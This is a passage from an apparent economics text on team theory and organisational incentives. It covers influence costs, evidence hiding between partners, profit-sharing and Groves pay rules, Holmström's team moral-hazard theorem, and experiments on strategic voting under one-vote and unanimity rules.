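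In cheap-talk models, people can distort information without spending time or money, but real managers prepare presentations, collect favourable figures and fly to head office. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called this influence activity. They use the term "influence costs" for the losses that arise when people try to sway decisions for private benefit, when they succeed, and when the organisation tries to control them (Milgrom and Roberts 1990). They see these costs as an important drawback of central control and part of the reason large firms do not absorb all their suppliers.

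IBM's personal computer division, based in Florida, is an example of how the costs can arise. In 1984 the company took power away from the division. According to a history cited in Powell's *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (2013), the division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in New York State, seeking approvals and dealing with internal politics, and left others to run much of the business.

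In Powell's model, two managers depend on each other and disagree about two decisions. They might be choosing how to market a product, with one wanting to stress its durability and the other its novelty. Both will see the same evidence, such as the results of a focus group, but each can spend time biasing it beforehand, perhaps by changing how the questions are phrased. The decision-maker knows this and corrects for it, so in equilibrium nobody is fooled. The managers bias the evidence anyway, because if one of them stopped, the decision-maker would go on correcting for a bias that was no longer there.

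Powell shows that the effort a manager puts into lobbying is

$$\text{decisions the manager does not control}\times\text{stake}\times\text{disagreement}\times\text{weight on the evidence}$$

and its cost is half the square of that effort. The cost rises faster than the effort because a busy manager gives up trivial work first and important work later.

Suppose each manager has a stake of 1 and one of them controls both decisions. Before the focus group, the uncertainty about what customers want has a variance of 1. The focus group halves it, so the decision-maker gives the results a weight of one-half. Better decisions are then worth 1 in total to the two managers. If their disagreement is also 1, the manager without control puts in an effort of 2 × 1 × 1 × ½ = 1, which costs 0.5, so the focus group is worth having. If the disagreement is 2, the effort doubles and its cost rises to 2, so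 the managers would do better to cancel the focus group.

Powell calls a rule of this kind a closed-door policy. A team whose members share an aim has no lobbying to prevent, so a closed door could only harm it. An observer who assumed a shared aim would therefore call it bad management to turn away readily available evidence. Milgrom and Roberts had explained promotion by seniority in a similar way. It sometimes promotes the wrong person, but it gives nobody a reason to spend working hours flattering the boss.

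A closed-door policy is hard to maintain because, once it has discouraged lobbying, both managers would gain by opening the door at the last minute. If they expect that to happen, the lobbying returns. Powell suggests that firms commit themselves to the policy by filling executives' diaries, putting their offices far away, or making decisions before the evidence is in.

The firm can also reduce the loss from lobbying by splitting control. If each manager controls one decision, each lobbies half as hard as the powerless manager did, and the total loss is half as large. But splitting control has a drawback when one manager has more at stake in both decisions. Powell concludes that closed doors go with concentrated power. Gibbons thinks this overturns the usual account, in which bureaucracy is an unfortunate side effect of bringing work inside a firm. In Powell's model, the firm chooses bureaucracy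 because concentrated power makes lobbying so tempting.

In a well-known survey, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturing firms on 18 management practices and found that firms with low scores also performed worse. Powell's model suggests an unusual explanation, that firms with a lot of internal disagreement would perform badly under any rules and would also be the ones to adopt rigid rules. Forcing them to loosen those rules would make them perform even worse. Powell acknowledges that the same correlation would appear if managers were simply making mistakes, and the survey alone can't separate the two explanations. An experiment that changed the practices of randomly chosen firms could, because the two explanations predict opposite effects on profit.

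### Hiding bad news from colleagues

Members may distort information even if they agree about which project is best and share its revenue. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* (Blanes i Vidal and Möller, 2008) studies people who choose a project together and must then each work to carry it out. These people can hide their evidence but cannot fake it, because it is verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable evidence as one of the two standard ways to model communication, along with cheap talk.

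Suppose two partners split a project's revenue equally. Revenue is the project's productivity times the partners' combined effort, and each partner bears a cost equal to half the square of their own effort. Project A's productivity is 10 if it suits the market and 5 if not. Project B's is 6 if it suits the market and 1 if not. Exactly one of the projects suits the market, and without further evidence both partners think there is an 80% chance that it is A.

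One partner now finds proof that B is right, while the other finds nothing. If the first partner reveals the proof, they choose B, each puts in an effort of 3, and each gets 13.5. If the first partner hides it, they choose A. The other partner expects a productivity of 9 and puts in an effort of 4.5, while the first, who knows productivity will be 5, puts in only 2.5. The first partner then gets 14.4 and the other gets 7.4. Hiding the proof reduces the partnership's total payoff by a fifth, but the first partner gains because the other works harder after overestimating productivity.

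These partners are a team in Holmström's sense, because they produce something together, but not in Marschak and Radner's, which requires a single shared objective. They share the revenue, but each bears the burden of their own effort. A researcher who saw only the revenue-sharing agreement could easily think they had the same objective.

If the informed partner had a 70% share, that partner would gain by revealing the proof, because they would lose more from the bad project. But the other partner would be even more tempted to hide evidence. Blanes i Vidal and Möller therefore recommend giving larger shares to the members with the best information. They also find that a team can be too big. Each new member may bring evidence, but members of a larger team have more reason to hide what they find. Team theory can also explain small teams, but it relies on the cost of communicating, whereas here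 members choose to hide evidence even though sharing it is free.

### How honest people are in the laboratory

The incentive view assumes that people will mislead others whenever it is in their interest. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested this in 2006 with a laboratory version of Crawford and Sobel's game. One player learned a number and sent a message about it to another, who then chose an action. As the theory predicts, the messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged. But senders revealed more than the theory predicts even in its most informative equilibrium, and receivers trusted them more than they should have.

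Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini ran an experiment in 2019 that was closer to the two-division firm, with managers who knew their own division's needs and could send cheap-talk messages. Subjects communicated much as the theory predicts, but made mistakes when they acted on what they had heard. Those in decentralised firms adapted too little to their divisions' needs, and those in centralised firms coordinated too little. In the example with *k* = 1, head office's predicted advantage over the divisions is only 0.05, so such mistakes could easily decide which arrangement does better.

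## Whether pay can give members a common aim

The two divisions exaggerated because each bore only part of the loss that its reports caused. Team theorists have a simple reply, which is to change that share through pay. If pay can make everyone want the same thing, a researcher can first find the best information structure for a team and add the pay rules later. Groves and Radner worked in this order, and Groves took up pay in a paper published the following year.

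### Paying everyone for the whole result

Groves treated incentives as a problem of "team formation" and looked for pay rules that would make employees who care only about their pay act as a team would. The most familiar rule, which pays a wage only to people who make the right decision, requires the head of the organisation to know what the right decision was. A head who knew that would hardly need the employees' information.

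Profit-sharing requires much less of the head. Each employee gets a fixed salary plus a share of the organisation's result. If the firm in the product example replaces each head's divisional bonus with 1% of its profit or loss on the product, both heads want that profit to be as high as possible, so the best team plan under polyarchy is an equilibrium. The average profit rises from $2.89 million to $3.33 million, and the two shares cost the firm only about $67,000 per decision.

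A share of the joint loss also stops the two divisions exaggerating. If division 2 is truthful and head office believes both reports, the expected joint loss when division 1 reports *r*<sub>1</sub> is

$$\left(\tfrac23 r_1-t_1\right)^2+\tfrac29 r_1^2+\tfrac13$$

which is lowest when *r*<sub>1</sub> = *t*<sub>1</sub>, so division 1 does best by telling the truth.

Under profit-sharing, one person's bad decision lowers everyone's pay, so Groves designed a second rule. Each subunit keeps its own profit, and the head adds the profit that the other subunits should make, based on everyone's reports, and subtracts a fixed fee. In the two-division firm, this amounts to charging each division (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)²/6, which is the loss its report appears to cause the other.

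Suppose that division 1's condition is 1.5 and division 2 reports 0. If division 1 reports truthfully, its own loss and the charge are each 0.375, for a total of 0.75. If it exaggerates by a third and reports 2, its own loss falls to 0.25 but the charge rises to 0.67, which raises the total to 0.92.

Groves's proof assumes that one subunit's circumstances are statistically independent of another's and that people respond to any gain, however small. Groves acknowledged that a larger share would probably motivate people more, but left this out of the analysis.

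The size of the share matters if managers care about anything besides pay. Suppose the head of division 1 has a share in the joint loss, but also a career that depends on the division's own results. If the two matter equally, the same calculation gives a report of 8*t*<sub>1</sub>/7, an exaggeration of about 14%. If the share matters nine times as much as the career, the exaggeration falls to about 3%, but even a larger share would not remove it completely.

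### Why hard work is different

Telling the truth takes no more effort than lying, so a small share can be enough to make people honest, but it may not be enough to make up for the effort of working hard.

Suppose four people produce something together. Output, in thousands of dollars, is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of *e* costs the person who makes it *e*²/2. The group does best if everyone chooses *e* = 1. Output is then 4, the total cost of effort is 2, and the surplus is 2. But if they share the output equally, each receives only a quarter of what an extra unit of effort produces. Each therefore maximises *e*/4 − *e*²/2 and chooses *e* = 1/4. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.875.

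| Members | Effort with equal shares | Surplus with equal shares | Best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 |

With equal shares, the surplus stays below 1 however many people join. Unequal shares produce an even smaller surplus, because a larger share for one member leaves less for the others.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no sharing rule can make the efficient efforts an equilibrium if pay depends only on total output and the members always divide exactly that output among themselves. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on the theorem, fills in the proof. Suppose one of the four cuts their effort from 1 to 0.9. The saved effort is worth 0.095 in pay to that person, so their pay must fall by at least that much to deter them. Nobody can tell who slacked,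 so all four must lose at least 0.095 each, or 0.38 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and because the members still divide all of it, their total pay also falls by only 0.1.

The members can avoid this if they don't have to divide the whole output among themselves. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus only if output reaches the efficient level. Here the bonus could be 0.75 for an output of at least 4. Each member is then left with 0.25 if all make full effort, and a member who slacks is left with zero or less. An outside owner keeps the remaining 1, or the whole output if it falls below 4.

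This gives the owner a reason to want the group to fail. If one member does nothing, output is 3 and the owner keeps it all. The owner could secretly pay that member 0.5 to do nothing, and both would gain at the expense of the three who worked. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this objection in 1984. The bonus also has a bad equilibrium in which nobody works, since reaching the target alone would take more effort than the bonus is worth to any member.

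The owner can remove the bad equilibrium by paying each member the whole output minus a fee of 3.25. This is Groves's profit-sharing rule with a share of 100% for everyone. Each member then gains the full value of any extra effort and chooses *e* = 1 whatever the others do. The rule gives the four members a common aim, but it gives the owner the opposite one, because the owner's take rises from 1 to 1.3 if output falls from 4 to 3.9.

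Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a firm needs an owner to watch the members, and the owner keeps what is left over as a reward for watching well. In Holmström's theory, the owner is useful even without watching anyone, because someone has to be able to take the money the members give up.

### When a group can share everything and still work hard

Holmström's theorem depends on pay being tied to a single total. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a group can almost always find an efficient rule that shares out exactly what it produces if its output has enough measurable dimensions. Four people who each choose one kind of effort need only two dimensions. Partners can also use information about one another. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that obtains honest information and efficient effort if the partnership can rank its members' efforts and write the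 ranking into its contracts. Many law and accounting partnerships already evaluate individuals when deciding bonuses and promotions.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that schemes like the fixed bonus do not generally work when members dislike risk. But such members may respond to what Rasmusen called a "massacre" contract. If output is low, it fines everyone but one person and gives that person the fines, so no money leaves the group.

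Groups that stay together have a gentler remedy. Suppose the four members share equally and all work hard, on the understanding that if anyone slacks, they will all go back to *e* = 1/4 for good. A member who slacks once gains 0.281 on that task and loses 0.281 on every later one. Slacking therefore leaves a member worse off on average if, after each task, the group is more likely than not to go on to another. Arya, Fellingham and Glover show more generally in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that when a team repeats a task, the incentives members give each other can replace part of their formal pay.

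These remedies do not always remove the problem. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* uses the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams of workers. It attributes two-thirds of the bonus system's inefficiency to incentives and free-riding within teams, and the rest to the simple form of the contract. It measures inefficiency against the profit the mine could have made with full information. Nobody observed that profit, so the split depends on the model used to estimate it.

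### Rewarding what the firm can measure

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows what it wants and can measure it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when people divide their time between work that is easy to measure and work that isn't. In one of their examples, a builder remodels a house, and the owner can easily check whether the job is finished on time but not whether the builder was careful.

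Suppose the builder is happy to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of a day's work is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. The builder spends four hours on each at the owner's request, for a value of 16. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, the builder spends every hour on speed and the value falls to zero, even if the bonus persuades the builder to work ten hours.

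Holmström and Milgrom warn of the same danger when people divide their work between their own projects and a team. If the firm cannot tell who contributed what to the team, rewarding individual projects will draw people away from teamwork. They argue that this helps explain why so many employees receive fixed pay even when firms could measure some of what they do.

A builder paid a fixed wage for an eight-hour day has no reason to prefer one use of those hours to another, and so is willing to do what the owner wants. In this respect, a salaried employee can resemble a member of Marschak and Radner's team without sharing in the profits. But the firm gives up the extra hours that a bonus might have bought.

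Before becoming an economist, Holmström had seen how hard it is to create a common aim through pay. In the lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), he describes being hired by Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, to run a planning model of the whole company. The model had thousands of variables and was meant to guide investment. The factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get them the money they thought they needed. Holmström came to distrust the data and recommended dropping the project. He then suggested making factories pay a market-like price for funds, which also failed.

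He now thinks that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided, and that within firms "high-powered financial incentives can be very dysfunctional". One of his examples is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

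A scandal shows that strong incentives can do harm, but not how often they do. The evidence on how firms pay their sales staff is more systematic. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found in the 1980s that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual performance was hard to judge or when work other than selling mattered. The employees received fixed wages, while the agents worked entirely on commission. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern.

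Firms can also redesign jobs. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, shows that holding workers jointly accountable can be best when multitask problems are severe, even if the firm could tie pay more closely to each person's tasks. But joint rewards do not suit every kind of work. Levenson (2011), in *The Economic Analysis of Teams*, cites Ruth Wageman's 1995 study of service technicians at Xerox, who performed better when their work and rewards were both individual or both collective than when the firm mixed the two.

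### Working for the group without being paid to

All these models assume that people weigh their own pay against their own effort. Foss and Lindenberg argue in *Teams, Team Motivation, and the Theory of the Firm* (2011) that people can also adopt a group's goal as their own, which they call team motivation, or joint production motivation. Someone with this motivation considers what the group needs, looks for ways to help, and shares useful knowledge without being asked.

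The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without talking. Each gets 5 if both choose High, 2 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. High looks like the obvious choice, but a player reasoning individually can justify it only by expecting the other to choose High with a probability above 2/7, and the other player is in the same position. If both expect Low, then Low is the best reply for each, so both choosing Low is an equilibrium. Team reasoning avoids this difficulty because High is the better plan for the pair.

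Pay cannot solve this problem, because the players' payoffs are already identical. Pay also cannot help two heads who want the same thing but always vote no under a unanimity rule. Team reasoning would give them a reason to abandon that equilibrium.

Members could also solve Holmström's problem by asking what the group should do. If all four do this, each will choose *e* = 1 even with equal shares, and each will end up with 0.5. But if one member reasons selfishly and chooses *e* = 1/4, that member gets 0.78 and the others get 0.31 each.

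Experiments support part of this view. In public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, many people contribute more than they would if they were purely selfish, and some pay to punish those who don't contribute. In a 2004 study that Foss and Lindenberg cite, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The researchers told some players it was the "Community Game" and others it was the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were the same, but players cooperated much more in the Community Game.

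Contributions to public goods tend to fall over time unless something supports them. Foss and Lindenberg attribute this to competition for attention between the goal of serving the group and the goals of gaining money or status and of feeling good now. In their account, the selfish goals usually win unless the organisation keeps the common one in view, so a large personal bonus could weaken the motivation it was meant to add to. They also expect the common goal to be harder to maintain as a firm grows, and they offer this as one limit on firm size.

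An incentive theorist could answer that people in firms cooperate because they will work together again, as the four members did when they feared going back to *e* = 1/4. The prospect of working together again cannot explain why a game's name changes how people play it. But an experiment with strangers and small stakes is weak evidence about a divisional manager whose career is at risk, and Foss and Lindenberg do not say how common team motivation is in real firms. They claim only that some firms sustain it, and that those firms can do better than would be possible under theories based on selfishness.

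### When selfish choices are already best for the team

A firm may not need to change anyone's motives if selfish members would make the right choices anyway. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) examines when this happens if each member chooses one number, such as an amount of effort, and any local low point in a cost is also its lowest point overall. Its main theorem is that every selfish equilibrium is best for the team if and only if each member's choice there meets one of two conditions. Either a small change in the choice would not affect the team's cost, or the member is already at the limit of what they can do and both the member and the team would benefit from going further in the same direction.

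The four equal partners meet neither condition. At *e* = 1/4, a little more effort from any one of them would add to the surplus at a rate of 3/4, and each is able to work harder. If the working day limited everyone to an effort of 0.2, however, each would choose 0.2 out of self-interest, and that would also be the best effort for the team. Members with different aims can therefore behave exactly like a team if the organisation tightly restricts what they can do.

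Xu and colleagues also put an upper limit on the distance between selfish choices and the team's best plan. The limit is the largest gap between the members' marginal incentives and the team's, divided by a measure of how sharply the team's costs curve. For the four partners, without the cap, the limit is 1.5, which equals the Euclidean distance between their selfish efforts of 1/4 each and the team's best efforts of 1 each. In other cases the distance may be smaller than the limit. The analysis leaves out chance and differences in what members know, so it cannot show whether a firm with private information will behave like a team.

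### When information and incentives can be studied separately

The two subjects begin to overlap once members have to work to find things out. Suppose that each manager in the two-division firm must exert effort equivalent to a loss of 0.4 to learn their own division's market condition. Each discovery reduces the expected joint loss by 2/3, whether or not the other division investigates. A team would therefore have both investigate.

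Now suppose the firm can measure only the joint loss, and the two managers bear it in fixed shares that add up to 100%. Both will report honestly whatever they learn. But if each bears half the loss, a manager gains only 1/3 from investigating, which is less than 0.4, so neither investigates. The firm can get one of them to investigate by giving that manager more than 60% of the loss, but it cannot do this for both.

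| Arrangement | Who investigates | Expected loss, including the cost of investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Both | 1.47 |
| Shares of 50% and 50% | Neither | 2.00 |
| Shares of 70% and 30% | The manager with 70% | 1.73 |

A researcher who chose the information structure first would tell both divisions to investigate, then find that no split of the loss would make both do it. With fixed shares, the best arrangement has just one informed division, which the researcher can discover only by considering information and pay together.

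Groves's second rule avoids the difficulty. Each manager bears their own division's loss and pays for the harm to the other division, so each gains the full 2/3 from investigating, and both investigate. The charges average 1/3 each, and head office can return that amount as a fixed payment. But the rule works only if the firm can keep the two divisions' losses separate and head office can absorb the difference when the charges are unusually high or low.

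Whether pay can give members a common aim also depends on what they know privately. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of specialist doctors treating one patient. A blood specialist may be able to tell that a neurological test is unnecessary, but has little reason to say so if another department pays for the test. In the paper's model of a team that works together repeatedly, sharing the surplus is enough to get honest information and efficient effort if members' private information is about how their work produces results. If it is about how burdensome they find the work, the team needs an outsider to break the budget, so that members' pay doesn't have to add up to what the team earns.

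The team theorist's order of work is therefore safest when members already have the information, can pass it on with little effort, and have no large stake apart from their pay. Recurring decisions with clear results may come close to meeting these conditions. Investment planning at Ahlstrom did not, because its managers cared about their own factories and head office had to rely on them for the numbers.

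## Whether members judge the same way under every decision rule

Even if pay or loyalty gives everyone in a firm the same aim, people may apply different standards under different rules for combining their judgements, as the two heads did in the product example. The standard screening calculations assume that each person's standard stays the same.

### When a vote is decisive

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed juries whose members all want the right verdict but have imperfect impressions of the evidence. If each of five jurors is right 70% of the time, and they judge independently, a majority of them will be right 84% of the time. Later writers long assumed that each juror votes as if deciding alone. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that a rational juror may not, even when all the jurors share the same aim.

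A vote changes the result only when it is decisive, that is, when the other votes are so balanced that it tips the outcome. A rational voter should therefore work out which vote would be best in that situation alone. The voter can also infer from being decisive how the others must have voted.

Take a committee of five reviewers like those in the earlier screening example, who each form a favourable impression of 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. A reviewer who has a favourable impression and decides alone will put the chance that the project is good at 73%, and approve it. Now suppose the committee needs only one yes. The reviewer's yes is decisive only if the other four all said no. If those four voted on their own impressions, the chance that the project is good is

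$$\frac{0.8\times0.2^4}{0.8\times0.2^4+0.3\times0.7^4}\approx 0.02$$

and the reviewer should say no. If all five must approve, the vote is decisive only when the other four said yes. The chance that the project is good is then 94% even if this reviewer's own impression is unfavourable, so the reviewer should say yes.

But the other reviewers can follow the same reasoning. If everyone always voted no under the one-vote rule, the other four no votes would carry no information, and a reviewer with a favourable impression should go back to voting yes. In the equilibrium where all five use the same strategy, reviewers with a favourable impression vote yes 38% of the time under the one-vote rule, and reviewers with an unfavourable impression vote yes 51% of the time under unanimity. The table compares this strategic voting with voting on one's own impression.

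| Yes votes needed, out of five | Good projects approved, own impression | Bad projects approved, own impression | Good projects approved, strategic voting | Bad projects approved, strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 84% | 46% |
| 3 | 94% | 16% | 94% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 60% | 13% |

Strategic voting serves the reviewers' common aim here. Under the one-vote rule, it leads the firm to reject some good projects but many more bad ones. Under majority rule, the reviewers have no reason to vote against their own impressions. The choice of rule still matters, but less than a calculation with fixed approval rates would suggest.

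*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) concludes that when jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule can convict more innocent defendants than a majority rule does, even though unanimity is meant to protect them. The same happens in the example if the committee has eleven members. It then approves about 15% of bad projects under unanimity and about 7% under a simple majority. If reviewers voted only on their own impressions, the committee would approve almost no bad projects under unanimity.

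Reviewers can behave this way without doing these calculations. Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien raise the possibility in *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation* that reviewers in a firm that rejects too much may simply give borderline projects the benefit of the doubt. Sah and Stiglitz predicted in 1986 that reviewers would be more lenient under unanimity than under polyarchy, but most later researchers left this out of their models.

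### A venture firm and nine start-ups

The partners of the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson noticed that promising companies, some of which later succeeded, often failed to get enough votes from the firm's investment committee. They changed the rule so that one partner's yes was enough to invest, expecting to make many more investments. But the partners became much less willing to vote yes, and the change did not have the effect they wanted.

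Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, open with this case and then test the idea in ten experiments. Participants acted as partners in a venture firm and voted on nine start-ups. The descriptions were of real companies that had graduated from the start-up programme Y Combinator, with the names changed. For example, "DeliverIt" was the food delivery company DoorDash.

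In the first experiment, 140 MBA students in teams of three to five voted, without discussion, on which companies to invest in. A team gained two points for each investment in a company that had succeeded and lost one for each that had failed, and its members expected their grade to reflect the total. Piezunka and Schilke told some teams that one yes vote would trigger an investment and others that it would take two. Students approved an average of 2.86 companies under the one-vote rule and 3.89 under the two-vote rule, 36% more. The differences in later experiments, mostly with working adults at online seminars, were smaller but in the same direction.

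| Participants | Rules compared | Approvals out of nine, easier rule | Approvals out of nine, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 MBA students | One yes or two yeses to invest | 2.86 | 3.89 |
| 351 at seminars | One yes or three yeses to invest | 3.74 | 4.65 |
| 328 at seminars, who could abstain | One yes or two yeses to invest | 3.67 | 4.16 |
| 232 at seminars | Three noes or one no to block | 4.66 | 5.26 |

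The researchers also varied group size and found no sign that the effect differed between groups of three and groups of six. Discussion before the vote weakened the effect, and the difference that remained in groups that talked was uncertain enough that it could have been zero. This fits the theory, since members who have heard what the others think learn less from imagining how they voted.

These results are evidence against fixed behaviour but not against common aims. Every member of a team received the same score, and Piezunka and Schilke assumed throughout that members wanted the same outcome. The results are consistent with team theory, because a team's best plan may well require members to vote differently under different rules. They are a problem for researchers who measure how people judge under one rule and use those measurements to predict what the organisation would do under another.

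### Do voters really reason from being decisive?

People could vote differently under the two rules without thinking about decisive votes, so Piezunka and Schilke tested the explanation in several ways. In one experiment, they asked participants whether they agreed that their yes would matter only if their teammates had a negative opinion of the company, and that it could hurt the team if everyone else said no. The answers statistically accounted for about a quarter of the difference between the one-vote and three-vote rules. This is weak support for the explanation, because a lone yes can hurt the team under the one-vote rule but not under the three-vote rule. Anyone who understood the instructions would therefore answer differently under the two rules, whether or not they inferred anything about the company.

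A better test kept the one-vote rule for everyone. Before voting, about half of the 401 participants wrote a short essay imagining that the team had invested only because of their yes. They had to say how many others must have voted yes, what that implied about the company, and whether their vote had been a good choice. The others wrote about teaching entrepreneurship. As predicted, those who had imagined casting the decisive vote approved fewer companies, an average of 3.45 against 3.84 for the others. However, the essay may also have worked by making people think about regret.

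The last experiment varied how much 99 executive MBA students knew about nine companies. For four of the companies, part of the text was blurred, and students were told that some teammates could read it. For the other five, each student had extra facts that the teammates lacked. The voting rule clearly affected votes on the blurred companies but had no detectable effect on votes on the others. The theory predicts this, because someone who knows more than the rest of the committee has less to learn from its votes. The students' willingness to take risks in a separate set of lotteries did not depend on the rule, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation.

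Even so, the students adjusted much less than fully strategic voters might. In the five-reviewer example, strategic voters would say yes nearly twice as often under a two-vote rule as under a one-vote rule, while the MBA students said yes only 36% more often. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how accurate the students' impressions were, but it suggests that a model in which everyone votes fully strategically could also be wrong.

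### What a five-person committee would approve

The averages from the first experiment show how much the change in voting could matter to a firm. Under the two-vote rule, each person approved an average of 3.89 companies out of nine, or 43%. If five people voted independently and every company were equally likely to get a yes, the committee would invest in about 72% of the companies.

If the firm lowered the threshold to one and nobody changed how they voted, the committee would invest in 94%. But each member becomes more cautious and approves only 2.86 out of nine, or 32%, so the committee invests in 85%. The reform raises the investment rate by about 14 percentage points, instead of the 22 that a screening model with fixed behaviour predicts. The members' caution cancels about two-fifths of the expected effect.

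Companies are not equally attractive. If half of them had a 70% chance of each person's yes under the two-vote rule and the other half about 16%, the average would still be 43%. If the lower threshold reduced both chances in the same proportion as in the experiment, the share of companies the committee invests in would rise from 58% to 72%. It would have risen to 79% if members had not changed how they voted. The exact figures depend on the mix of companies, but in both cases the firm gets much, but not all, of the increase it wanted.

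When Piezunka and Schilke combined the actual votes of 50 teams, they found no statistically significant difference in the number of investments between the one-vote and two-vote rules (p = 0.09). They take this as a sign that members' caution largely offset the easier one-vote rule. But with so few teams, the result is also compatible with a sizeable increase like the one calculated here. Felipe Csaszar's study of mutual funds also suggests an increase, since funds with polyarchy-like structures accepted more investments even though their managers were free to adapt. Screening models that assume fixed behaviour therefore seem to predict the direction of a rule's effect correctly but exaggerate its size.

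Piezunka and Schilke suggest that a firm that wants the full effect of a lower threshold could lower it without telling the committee. That would probably increase the number of investments but not their quality. In the five-reviewer example, if members did not know that one yes was enough and voted on their own impressions, the committee would approve 83% of bad projects instead of 46%.

### People may loosen their standards more readily than they tighten them

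To tell whether people become stricter under a one-vote rule or more lenient under a two-vote rule, a researcher needs to compare both with how people judge alone. *Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with 176 participants, who judged pictures of a red circle on a line. The circle's size and position determined whether accepting the picture would earn or lose money. Participants practised on 100 pictures and then judged 200 more, either alone or in pairs. In each pair, one member judged first, and the other saw the picture only if the first had not settled the matter.

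In the last 50 pictures, people working alone accepted 47%, pairs under unanimity 37% and pairs under a basic polyarchy 60%. Members of the unanimity pairs had loosened their own standards, as Sah and Stiglitz predicted, but not enough to cancel the effect of the rule. Members of the polyarchy pairs had not measurably tightened theirs, though with only 15 to 18 pairs in each arrangement, the experiment could have missed a modest change. When members of a polyarchy shared the payoff, which gave them the most reason to be strict, the data did rule out the full adjustment that the theory predicts.

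Christensen and colleagues think that unanimity makes people notice that they depend on each other, because nothing goes ahead unless both agree. In a polyarchy each can accept a picture alone, so the partner is easier to forget. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is hard to reconcile with the Draper Fisher Jurvetson partners, who became stricter when one partner's yes was enough. Those partners knew one another and had watched the firm change its rule, while the laboratory pairs were anonymous and worked under only one rule.

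Position also mattered. When the same member of a polyarchy always judged first, that person became more lenient, although the pair needed them to be stricter. Sah and Stiglitz had predicted that members of a polyarchy would be stricter if they shared the payoff than if it all went to whoever accepted the project, but the experiment showed no such difference.

The screening literature also assumes that people in an organisation can tell good projects from bad ones as well as they can alone. In most of the arrangements, people working in pairs were worse at telling the two apart, though this is less certain for some of the polyarchies. Christensen and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor feedback. Under unanimity, for example, the second member sees only the pictures that the first has let through, and so learns from an unrepresentative sample. Some members may also have made less effort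 because a partner was there to catch mistakes. Reduced effort cannot be the whole explanation, because judgement also seemed to worsen in polyarchies where each person was paid individually.

### Sharing the blame

Requiring more yes votes can also make people more likely to vote yes even when they have nothing to learn from other people's votes. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021), in *Moral transgressions by groups*, asked people in groups of three to vote on whether to take $1.50 set aside for a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. If enough of them voted yes, each would get 50 cents. Everyone knew what they would gain and what the charity would lose. When one yes vote was enough, 67% voted to take the money, compared with 73% when two were needed and 79% when all three were.

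Under the easier rules, some people may have voted no in the hope that others would take the money for them. To remove that possibility, the researchers asked one member of each group how they would vote given each possible number of yes votes from the other two, and looked only at the answers where that member's vote would be decisive. In those cases, 49% voted to take the money under the one-vote rule, 63% under the two-vote rule and 78% under unanimity.

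Feess and colleagues identify two motives. People feel less guilty when others who could have stopped the decision share responsibility for it, and they like to go along with what their group wants. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the other two members' votes with random ones, so those members could express a wish but not affect the outcome. The gap between the one-vote rule and unanimity shrank to 17 percentage points, from 27 in a comparable version with real votes. When the researchers also held the other members' wishes constant, the rule no longer made a difference.

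Participants in the venture experiments may have had similar feelings, since a failed investment is easier to live with if a teammate had to approve it too. Piezunka and Schilke mention this possibility but did not test it. They found that well-informed members ignored the rule, which the inference from decisive votes explains better than shared blame does, though someone with the best information may also worry less about blame. The firm should care which explanation is right, even if a researcher who only wants to predict votes may not need to know. A member who draws the right inference helps the firm choose well, while one who relaxes because others share the blame may approve projects they believe are bad.

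### Why managers may pass fewer ideas up

In a tall hierarchy, several superiors must approve an idea after a middle manager does. Managers who care about the firm's results should become more lenient as the number of superiors grows, since someone above them will catch their mistakes. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) found the opposite in a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. The company had invited all its staff to suggest improvements, and middle managers decided which ones to send to their superiors for use across the business. In 9,765 evaluations, managers in units with taller hierarchies sent fewer ideas up, after adjustments for the ideas' apparent quality, the managers' experience and the size of the unit.

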